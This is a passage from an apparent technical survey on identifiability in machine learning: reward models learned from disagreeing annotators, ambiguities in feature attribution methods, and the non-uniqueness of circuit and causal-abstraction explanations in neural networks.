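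Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a more restricted model. The log-odds that an annotator prefers one reply to another equal the difference in reward times the annotator's reliability, a number that depends on features such as age or expertise. As with an unknown β in the previous section, this does not determine the scale of the rewards. It does not determine their sign either, since a reliability of −1 with a difference of −1 gives the same preference as a reliability of 1 with a difference of 1. To fix the scale and the sign, the model assumes that part of the reliability is a known, nonzero function of the features. The learned part must also be unable to reproduce this function, because otherwise it could compensate for any rescaling.

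Researchers can also try to change the people instead of the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran human studies on whether people can be led to express their preferences as a chosen model assumes. Success would make the assumed choice rule more accurate for the labels, but it would not show how those people choose elsewhere.

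### What a split vote means

Preference data for language models usually combine the answers of many annotators, so differences between people become part of the unknown choice rule. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what can be learned when annotators disagree about which of two replies is better.

In their model, each annotator has a stable type z. An answer is +1 for the first reply, −1 for the second, or 0 for no strict preference, which covers ties and refusals. For type z, m(z) is the average answer and a(z) is the probability of a 0. If the interface forces a choice, a fair coin replaces each 0. Three quantities describe the population:

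- μ, the average of m(z), is the overall preference.
- τ, the variance of m(z) between annotators, is the persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a(z), is the share of answers that express no preference.

When anonymous annotators must choose between two replies, they pick the first with probability (1 + μ)/2, so their choices determine only μ. Three very different populations would all split 50–50.

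| Population | μ | τ | α | Same answer when asked again | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks on a whim each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick the first reply, half the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Each case also calls for a different response. A developer might average many answers to cancel out people's whims, offer a divided population two versions of the model, and ask people without a preference a better question.

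Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices leave exactly this region open:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limits hold because a type that gives no preference with probability a(z) has an average answer m(z) of at most 1 − a(z) in size. Averaging over types gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m(z) lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its size, so the average of m(z)² is also at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ. For each point in the region, there is a population that realises it. If the vote is 70–30, for example, μ is 0.4. Up to 60 per cent of the answers could then be given without a preference, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

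Asking the same person twice identifies τ. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two answers. If they are independent once the type is fixed, the average of Y₁Y₂ for type z is m(z) × m(z) = m(z)². Averaging over types and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = average of m(z)² − μ² = τ.

An equivalent form uses rates of disagreement. Two answers of ±1 differ with probability (1 − the average of their product)/2. This is (1 − μ²)/2 for two different people and (1 − μ² − τ)/2 for one person asked twice, so the two probabilities differ by τ/2. With a 70–30 vote, two people disagree 42 per cent of the time. If individuals contradict themselves 12 per cent of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.6, and α is at most 0.24.

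Allowing annotators to abstain reveals α directly, and μ as well, but not τ. Identifying all three quantities takes both changes.

The weakest assumption is that an annotator's repeated answers are independent. An annotator who picked on a whim but remembers the first answer will probably repeat it, which makes the whim look like a lasting preference. It is also optimistic to assume that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If 40 per cent of people have no preference and always pick the reply listed first, while the others are evenly divided, the vote is 70–30 even though the population favours neither reply. A high τ is also ambiguous, because it could come from different values or from different readings of the instructions.

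Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated answers to 360 questions, split equally among cases that called for averaging, personalising and asking again. Each question had 512 forced choices, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers with an abstain option. The repeats distinguished the personalising cases from the rest but could not separate the other two kinds, and the abstentions distinguished only the cases for asking again. Using both identified all three kinds reliably. The rule that used only forced choices always chose averaging, so its accuracy was near chance by construction. No other rule limited to forced choices could have done better on average, because the three groups had the same set of values of μ.

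The simulation followed the model's assumptions, so it checks the arithmetic but not whether real annotators behave that way. The method also needs many labels. For this design, the paper's guarantee of getting all 360 cases right with 95 per cent probability requires about 20,000 repeated pairs per question, although far fewer worked in practice. Estimating the average τ over a whole dataset takes many fewer labels, because the disagreement formula also holds for averages over questions. With many questions, two annotators per question are enough if one of them answers twice.

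### Hidden context

Most reward modeling fits one reward to all the labels, without these distinctions. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a small penalty on large rewards. The result follows because the fit matches each reply's predicted win rate to its actual one, apart from the effect of the penalty, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

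In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users come from high-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 from essay tips and nothing from information about the Pell Grant, a grant for low-income students. The other 20 per cent gain 10 from the grant information and nothing from the tips. The grant information is worth 2 on average and the tips 0.8, but the tips win 80 per cent of comparisons and so get the higher reward. If the low-income students gained only 1 from the grant information, the comparison labels would be the same, but the tips would be better on average. The average benefit is therefore not identifiable from these labels.

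In the previous section, noisy comparisons revealed the strength of a preference only because the form of the noise was known. Here the 80 per cent measures how many people prefer the tips, not how strongly they prefer them.

The Borda count also depends on which other replies are in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent and it gets the highest reward. Without C, A would come first. The majority could also put A first by pretending to rank C above B, which would lower B's average to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

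Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each reply. They tried it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels that distinguished the two. The method gave uncertain scores to replies on which the two goals conflicted. Penalising this uncertainty made the reward model much less likely to give the higher score to replies produced by jailbreaks.

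### Variance and anchors

An estimated spread is hard to interpret if the labels do not determine it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show this for a model in which each reply's value varies across judgements as a Gaussian with mean r and standard deviation s. The first of two replies wins with probability

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give the first reply a 76 per cent chance of winning, and so do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.

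Two anchors per reply remove the ambiguity. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a reply's value exceeds two known thresholds, t₁ and t₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good". Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then r − t₁ = sz₁ and r − t₂ = sz₂, so

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + sz₁.

For example, let the thresholds be 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of judgements put a reply above 0 and 50 per cent put it above 1, then r = 1 and s = 1. If 69 per cent put a second reply above 0 and 50 per cent put it above 1, then r is still 1 but s is 2, so the second reply is more divisive. One anchor is not enough, because the threshold at 1 alone cannot distinguish the two replies. Two anchors identify r and s without any comparisons, though comparisons make the estimates more precise.

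Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. When they trained a small Llama model on one of these, MultiPref, accuracy on the RewardBench test was 71.7 per cent for Bradley–Terry, 73.2 per cent for the Gaussian model without anchors, and between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent with anchors. On a second test, one of the anchored models scored lower than the same Bradley–Terry model, at 58.2 per cent compared with 59.3.

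Fang and colleagues derived the anchor labels in these experiments from model scores rather than from the annotators. They took scores from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, and recorded whether each score exceeded the thresholds. The theorem requires the anchors and the comparisons to measure the same underlying value. With a single artificial score per reply, the estimated spread may reflect how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people disagree. Some of the improvement may also come from copying a stronger model's judgements, since the baselines did not receive its scores. Asking several people whether each reply is acceptable and whether it is good would match the theorem more closely.

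## Feature attributions of a known function

A bank's engineers can feed their loan model any input and see its output, whereas a person's reward and choice rule are hidden. To explain a refusal, the engineers often use an attribution, a list of numbers that divides one output among the input features, such as income and debt. Attributions are ambiguous even though the function is known, because different methods measure different things. The bank could also have trained another model that predicts equally well but has different attributions.

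*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution the players are features, and a value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Suppose we reveal the features one at a time and record how much each changes v. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With two features,

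φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

For a given v, four axioms single out this division:

- Completeness: the credits add up to the value with all features known minus the value with none.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get equal credit.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets no credit.
- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of their credits.

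To see why, consider a game whose value is 1 if S contains every member of some group T and 0 otherwise. Features outside T get zero credit by the dummy axiom, and each member of T gets 1/|T| by symmetry and completeness. Apart from a constant, every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the credits for all of them.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies to differentiable models. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

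φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

These credits add up to f(x) − f(x′). The method also satisfies linearity and a version of the dummy axiom. As *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* explains, Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output on every input must have the same attributions. This is the constancy criterion, with the attribution as the property.

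Other paths from x′ to x also satisfy these axioms. Among single-path methods, Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it treats interchangeable features equally. But Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy the same axioms by averaging over paths that change one feature at a time. Singling out Integrated Gradients from such averages requires further axioms. For example, one axiom requires that when features affect the output only through their sum, each gets credit in proportion to how much it changed.

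Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Let f = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Integrated Gradients integrates the partial derivatives along the straight line (t, t) from baseline to input. These are t² for x₁ and 2t² for x₂, so the attributions are ⅓ and ⅔.

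This disagreement comes from the curvature of f. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that for a linear model, the only attribution satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom (which they call sensitivity) is each feature's weight times its change from the baseline. For smooth models, they bound how far the attribution can differ from a similar formula by the model's largest curvature, provided that small changes to the model cause only small changes in the attribution.

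### A duplicated feature

The choice of value function can matter even for a linear model. Suppose f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0, and the input is (1, 1). We can calculate v when only x₂ is known in two ways. We can replace x₁ with values drawn from the data independently of x₂, which gives an average output of 0. Or we can average the output over only the data points with x₂ = 1, which gives 1 because they all have x₁ = 1.

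| Known features | Missing features replaced independently | Missing features conditioned on the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Credits for x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

Both columns are correct Shapley values, and the axioms hold for each value function. But the second column gives x₂ half the credit, although f ignores it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's result rules this out for any method that satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom as conditions on f itself. The first column shows which features the model uses, while the second also reflects the information that features carry about one another, much as a probe can decode information that a network never uses. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

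The better choice depends on the purpose. An applicant who can change x₂ without changing x₁ needs to know that this won't affect the decision. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's output tracks a protected characteristic may care about the association even if the model never receives that characteristic directly.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too restrictive and instead build attributions from those of very simple functions. One version, for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, credits each feature with the average output when that feature is fixed at its input value. For f = x₁ and the input (1, 1), the credits are 1 and ½. The second feature again receives credit although f does not use it, so even without the axioms, one must still specify what the credits measure.

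Now compare three models that agree on all the data, where x₁ = x₂.

| Model | Output at (1, −1) | Credits, replaced independently | Credits, conditioned on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| x₂ | −1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The bank can identify which of the three models it has with a single query at (1, −1), but its training data gave no reason to prefer that model to the other two. The conditional credits are the same for all three models because they depend only on outputs for inputs that occur in the data. The independent credits depend on outputs for combinations that never occur, which training did not constrain.

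A related dispute concerns suppressor variables, which are not associated with the target but help a model remove noise. Suppose one sensor reads x₁ = signal + drift and another reads x₂ = drift. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 0 and the drift is 1, independent replacement gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of −1. Conditioning gives ¼ and −¼ if the signal and drift are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and equal variance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both kinds of Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and several other methods among those that credit suppressors. Such credit would mislead someone looking for variables associated with the signal, but it is appropriate for someone asking what the model uses, since the model would be less accurate without x₂.

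### Questions that attributions cannot answer

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that for sufficiently rich classes of models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at this task. Such methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of approximations to Shapley values.

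Suppose a loan score depends only on income, which has five equally common levels. An applicant at level 2 wants to know whether moving to level 3 would help.

| Income level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Score in model B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Score in model C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In all three models, the applicant's score is 5 and the average score is 3, so income gets a credit of 2. But a higher income would raise the score in A, lower it in B and make no difference in C. If a rule uses only the credits and outputs "it would help" with probability p, it is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, so its worst-case accuracy over these two models is at most 1/2. The attribution is therefore too ambiguous, in the sense used earlier for rewards, to predict whether a higher income would help.

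The general argument has three premises.

- If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit must be the value of its own function minus that function's average over the baseline data. Completeness gives this result if linearity also requires each credit to depend only on the feature's own function. Without this requirement, a method could report one feature's slope as its credit and assign the remainder to another feature.
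- The class of models must be rich enough that a change near the input can be offset elsewhere, as the scores at levels 1 and 3 offset each other here. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- Some of the baseline data must lie outside the region that the question is about, so that there is somewhere to make the offsetting change.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for a typical trained network. If the score had to be a straight line in income, a positive credit for someone with above-average income would mean that the score rises with income. The theorem shows that a user needs an assumption of this kind about the model, and completeness and linearity do not supply one.

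The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. At level 2 it is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, which answers the applicant's question if the score changes linearly between levels. It would not help with a question about level 4, where the score in A drops to 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Here a single query at level 3 is enough. For a question about a region, such as how often a higher income would help applicants with similar forms, one can sample forms from the region and compare their scores before and after raising the income. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 sampled forms give the proportion to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however many features the model has. Finding rare behaviour can take more queries. If a higher income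 lowers the score on one form in a million, it takes about three million samples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an example.

This remedy works only when the user already knows what to ask. Someone who doesn't may still find an attribution useful for choosing what to test. The user must also decide which changes to allow, because raising income while holding everything else fixed may produce a form that no real applicant would submit.

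### Rankings that change with retraining

Many reports of attributions only rank the features by overall importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can have all of the following properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
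- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It ranks every pair of features, with no ties. They call this completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. The models x₁ and x₂ above are such a pair. A ranking without ties must put one of the features first. If the ranking is stable, it puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

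The proof is very short, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the conclusion already follows from assuming the Rashomon property. The result's practical relevance therefore depends on how often that property holds. They argue that it must hold when two features play the same role in the data and a random training procedure treats them alike. Each order of the two features is then equally likely, so two training runs disagree half the time if neither produces a tie. Correlation alone does not guarantee the property, because if one of two correlated features has a much stronger effect on the outcome, every good model may rank it first.

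Conditioning on the data solves the problem only if the features are exact duplicates. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9. At the input (1, 1), the conditional credits for x₁ and x₂ are 0.55 and 0.45 under the model x₁, and 0.45 and 0.55 under the model x₂. The gap is smaller than with independent replacement, but which feature gets more credit still depends on the model.

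Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They also derived formulas for the size of the imbalance. For gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the previous ones, the idealised formula gives the dominant feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is their correlation. This ratio is about 5.3 for ρ = 0.9, but the corresponding ratio in their simulations was only between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They checked their proofs by computer, but a proof checker cannot test the simplified axioms about how trees choose features, which the boosting formulas assume.

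Their remedy is to train many models and average the attributions. Suppose the average difference between two features' attributions is Δ, and its standard deviation across models is σ. The average over M models then has the wrong sign at most about 5 per cent of the time if

M ≥ 2.71σ²/Δ².

If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough, but if Δ is a tenth of σ, it takes 271. If Δ is zero, no number of models is enough, and the pair should be reported as tied. Averaging therefore restores stability by no longer requiring every pair to be ranked.

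Averaging over training runs also changes what the attribution describes. If half of the runs produce the model x₁ and half produce x₂, each feature gets an average credit of ½. These credits accurately describe what the data and training procedure support, but they are wrong about the model x₁, which the bank may be using. An applicant refused by that model needs the attribution for that model, even if retraining could change it.

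Neural networks show similar instability. *Signal or noise?* compared electrocardiogram classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper presents this as a conflict with implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks with identical outputs on every input. Networks can all be accurate without meeting that condition, so the attributions may have differed because the networks computed different functions.

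### Gradients of logits

Even for a single classifier, someone has to choose which output to explain. Many attribution methods use the logit of one class, which is its score before the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any differentiable function g(x) to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient.

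For example, suppose a two-class classifier has logits 2x₁ and 0. The gradient of the first logit is (2, 0), so x₁ seems to be the only feature that matters. Adding g(x) = 5x₂ − 2x₁ to both logits changes them to 5x₂ and 5x₂ − 2x₁. The gradient of the first logit is now (0, 5), so x₂ seems to be the only feature that matters. The difference between the logits is still 2x₁, so every prediction stays the same.

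This doesn't violate implementation invariance, since the two logits are different functions. But an individual logit is not identifiable from the classifier's predictions, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are ambiguous when applied to one. Sarpong and Commey treat a logit as the standard output to explain when there are several classes. Attributions of the difference between two logits, or of the logarithm of a class's probability, don't have this ambiguity. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise notes that two training runs could give models with the same outputs and the same gradients after the softmax, but very different gradients before it.

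Gradients taken after the softmax are also close to zero when the classifier is very confident, and they can change a great deal when the predictions barely change. In one dimension, for example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its gradient by up to 10.

Logit gradients often highlight recognisable objects, which is surprising if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because logits also define an implicit model of the data. If the density of images in class i is proportional to exp(fᵢ(x)), where fᵢ is the logit, then the gradient of the logit is the gradient of the log density. It shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class under this implicit model. The map could look sensible because it follows the structure of real images, whether or not the classifier relies on that structure.

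They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by training networks to make the implicit model fit the data better or worse. To evaluate the gradients, they removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy fell. Gradients from the network with the better-fitting implicit model identified unimportant pixels more reliably. These gradients even identified the pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This supports the view that the maps partly reflect the data rather than the classifier being explained.

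The cause of the improvement is less certain, because penalising large logit gradients produced a similar improvement without explicitly training the implicit model. Accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.6 per cent. Such a penalty also favours some choices of g over others, so it selects among classifiers that make the same predictions.

### Attribution maps with a guarantee

A penalty of this kind can help identify an attribution when there is a true one to recover. In *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) look for the connections between latent factors and recorded neurons, such as which of a rat's neurons respond to its position. The true attribution map is a property of the process that generated the recordings, not of any particular trained model, so the problem is again one of recovering latent factors.

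Let x = g(z), where z contains the latent factors and x the neural activity. The Jacobian of g contains the slope of each neuron's activity with respect to each factor. A zero entry means the factor does not affect the neuron. The xCEBRA method trains an encoder f to recover the factors from x while keeping the encoder's Jacobian as small as possible. It then computes the pseudo-inverse of that Jacobian, which generalises the matrix inverse to matrices that aren't square.

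The duplicated feature shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose two neurons both equal the rat's position, so x₁ = x₂ = z and both true slopes are 1. The encoders x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 recover the position perfectly. Their Jacobians are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), with sums of squares 1, 1 and ½. The penalty selects the average, which has the smallest sum of squares of the linear encoders that recover the position perfectly. The pseudo-inverse of a single row is the row divided by its sum of squares, so the result is (1, 1), the correct map. The encoder x₁ would have given (1, 0) and missed the second neuron.

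The two-sensor example shows why the inverse is needed. The encoder for the signal is x₁ − x₂, which has a slope of 1 for the first sensor and −1 for the second, although the signal has no effect on the second sensor. If the encoder also recovers the drift, its full Jacobian has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The inverse has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which show that the first sensor responds to both signal and drift, and the second only to drift. Inverting the signal's row alone would give effects of ½ and −½ instead of the correct 1 and 0. The method therefore has to recover the other factors too, including any that nobody measured.

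The theorem assumes that different values of the factors never produce the same recording. It also assumes that the groups of factors change independently given their values at the previous time step, that the probability of each change has a form that matches the training objective, and that the encoder reaches the minimum of its loss with unlimited data. Under these assumptions, the encoder recovers each group of factors up to an invertible linear map L that does not mix groups, so f(g(z)) = Lz. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of f times the Jacobian of g equals L. Among the encoders that satisfy this, the one with the smallest Jacobian has a pseudo-inverse equal to the Jacobian of g times L⁻¹. Since L⁻¹ does not mix groups, if no factor in a group affects a neuron, the neuron's entries for that group in the pseudo-inverse are still zero. The size of the nonzero entries is not identifiable.

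Schneider and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with four to nine latent dimensions and 100,000 samples per dataset. The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for telling true connections from missing ones. Supervised training recovers only the measured factors, while hybrid training also recovers unmeasured ones.

| Attribution method | Supervised, with penalty | Hybrid, no penalty | Hybrid, with penalty |
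|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (shuffled features) | 89.2 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.9 | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| Encoder gradient | 93.0 | 79.2 | 88.0 |
| Inverted gradient | 92.9 | 87.9 | 98.2 |

The combination covered by the theorem did best, and leaving out any one of its three parts lowered the score by at least five points. The test compared attributions with the process behind the data, so the lower scores for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do not show that they explained the encoder badly. The artificial data was also designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. On more realistic simulated recordings of 400 neurons, several methods scored 100 per cent, so that test could not separate them. Schneider and colleagues also applied xCEBRA to recordings from real rats, and its attributions could be used to identify known cell types, but the true connections in those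 recordings are unknown.

One premise is partly testable. They prove that if a measured variable is unrelated to the latent factors, the training loss for that variable cannot fall below chance level. An analyst can therefore discard such a variable before interpreting the map. A loss below chance shows that the variable is related to the recordings, but it does not show that the factors change independently or that the recordings determine them.

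## Features and circuits inside a trained network

Unlike input attribution, mechanistic interpretability involves searching inside a trained network for an algorithm that people can understand. An explanation consists of the algorithm and where in the network each of its steps happens. Researchers can read and change every weight and activation, so they have far more evidence than the network's predictions alone, but many explanations can still pass the usual tests.

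### Every circuit in a small network

Researchers usually explain a network's behaviour in one of two ways. They may look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons. They may instead start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate variables. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether either method leads to a single answer, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

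A hand-built network that computes XOR shows the difficulty. It should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. Each of its four hidden neurons computes a sum and outputs it, or outputs 0 if the sum is negative. The network's score is ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ to h₄ are the hidden neurons' outputs, and the network outputs 1 if the score is above 0.25.

| a, b | h₁ (a + b) | h₂ (a + b − 1) | h₃ (a − b) | h₄ (b − a) | Score |
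|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only h₁ and h₂, the scores become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so every answer is still right. This circuit checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Keeping only h₃ and h₄ gives the same scores by a different algorithm. It checks for a without b, or b without a. Six of the 15 possible sets of hidden neurons answer every input correctly.

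Single neurons are ambiguous too. h₁ computes OR if we count it as "on" at 1 or 2, and AND if we count it as "on" only at 2. Méloux and colleagues accept an interpretation only if the readings of a neuron's inputs determine the reading of the neuron. In the circuit of h₁ and h₂, this requirement rules out reading h₁ as AND, because both neurons would then be off for (0, 0) and for (1, 0), which need different outputs.

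Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran each possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. Starting instead from candidate algorithms, they tried only two and found 159 ways to match one or the other perfectly to the network's neurons.

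Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and about 910,000 with five, even though the search left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

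These counts exaggerate the disagreement, since some circuits may just be a smaller circuit with extra neurons. Four of the six circuits in the hand-built network are like this. But the two smallest describe different algorithms, and counting errors can't show which is right. In a larger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so it is unknown how far the problem extends.

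### Swapping internal values

Running a circuit by itself shows that it is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the full network depends on it. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, which requires that changing a variable in the proposed algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

The usual test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

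Suppose the algorithm computes P ("at least one input is 1") and Q ("both are 1"), and we match P to h₁ and Q to h₂. We run the full network on (1, 0) but replace h₁ with its value from (0, 0). P is now 0, so the algorithm predicts 0. But h₃ is still 1, so the score is 0.5 and the network outputs 1. The match fails because the network can also reach the answer through h₃.

If we match P to h₁, h₃ and h₄ together, every swap gives the predicted answer. The rival algorithm fails however we divide the neurons, because switching off "a without b" requires replacing h₁ and h₃, switching off "b without a" requires replacing h₁ and h₄, and two variables cannot share a neuron. Interchange interventions therefore rule out one of the two algorithms for this network, but they did not do so for the trained XOR network, where both of Méloux and colleagues' candidates reached 100 per cent accuracy.

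### Alignment maps that are too flexible

A network may spread one variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, transforms a layer's activations with an invertible alignment map, swaps some of the new coordinates with those from another input, and transforms the result back. It trains the map so that the network's answers after the swap match those of the algorithm being compared with the network. The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that each variable occupies its own directions in activation space.

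Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
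- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

At a single layer of an XOR network, for example, the map can have two coordinates, u for the algorithm's first variable and v for its second. The four inputs have different activations, so the map can give each input its own value of u and its own value of v, which makes 16 combinations of u and v. Four come from real inputs, and the map must send them back to the network's real activations. The other 12 arise only from swaps, so the map can send each one to any activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds, whatever the two variables are, because the map itself stores the algorithm's answers.

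Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the name that is repeated. With a flexible nonlinear map, this algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when their weights were random. Models with random weights cannot do the task, so the fifth condition fails and the map must have supplied the missing computation.

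The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. The most flexible map scored close to 100 per cent throughout training, while a linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers who have reason to think the encoding is linear can consider only linear maps, which removes candidates from M. But the interchange test cannot justify this restriction, because its results depend on which maps it allows. There is also evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly.

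Two checks can expose a class of maps that is too flexible. The first is to try the maps on a network with random weights. If they succeed there too, their success on the trained network means little. The second is to test the maps on data they weren't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from the training data, accuracy was low. Linear maps may also be too flexible, since they sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself.

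### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Even if the algorithm is hard to identify, researchers can still ask whether two networks use the same one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

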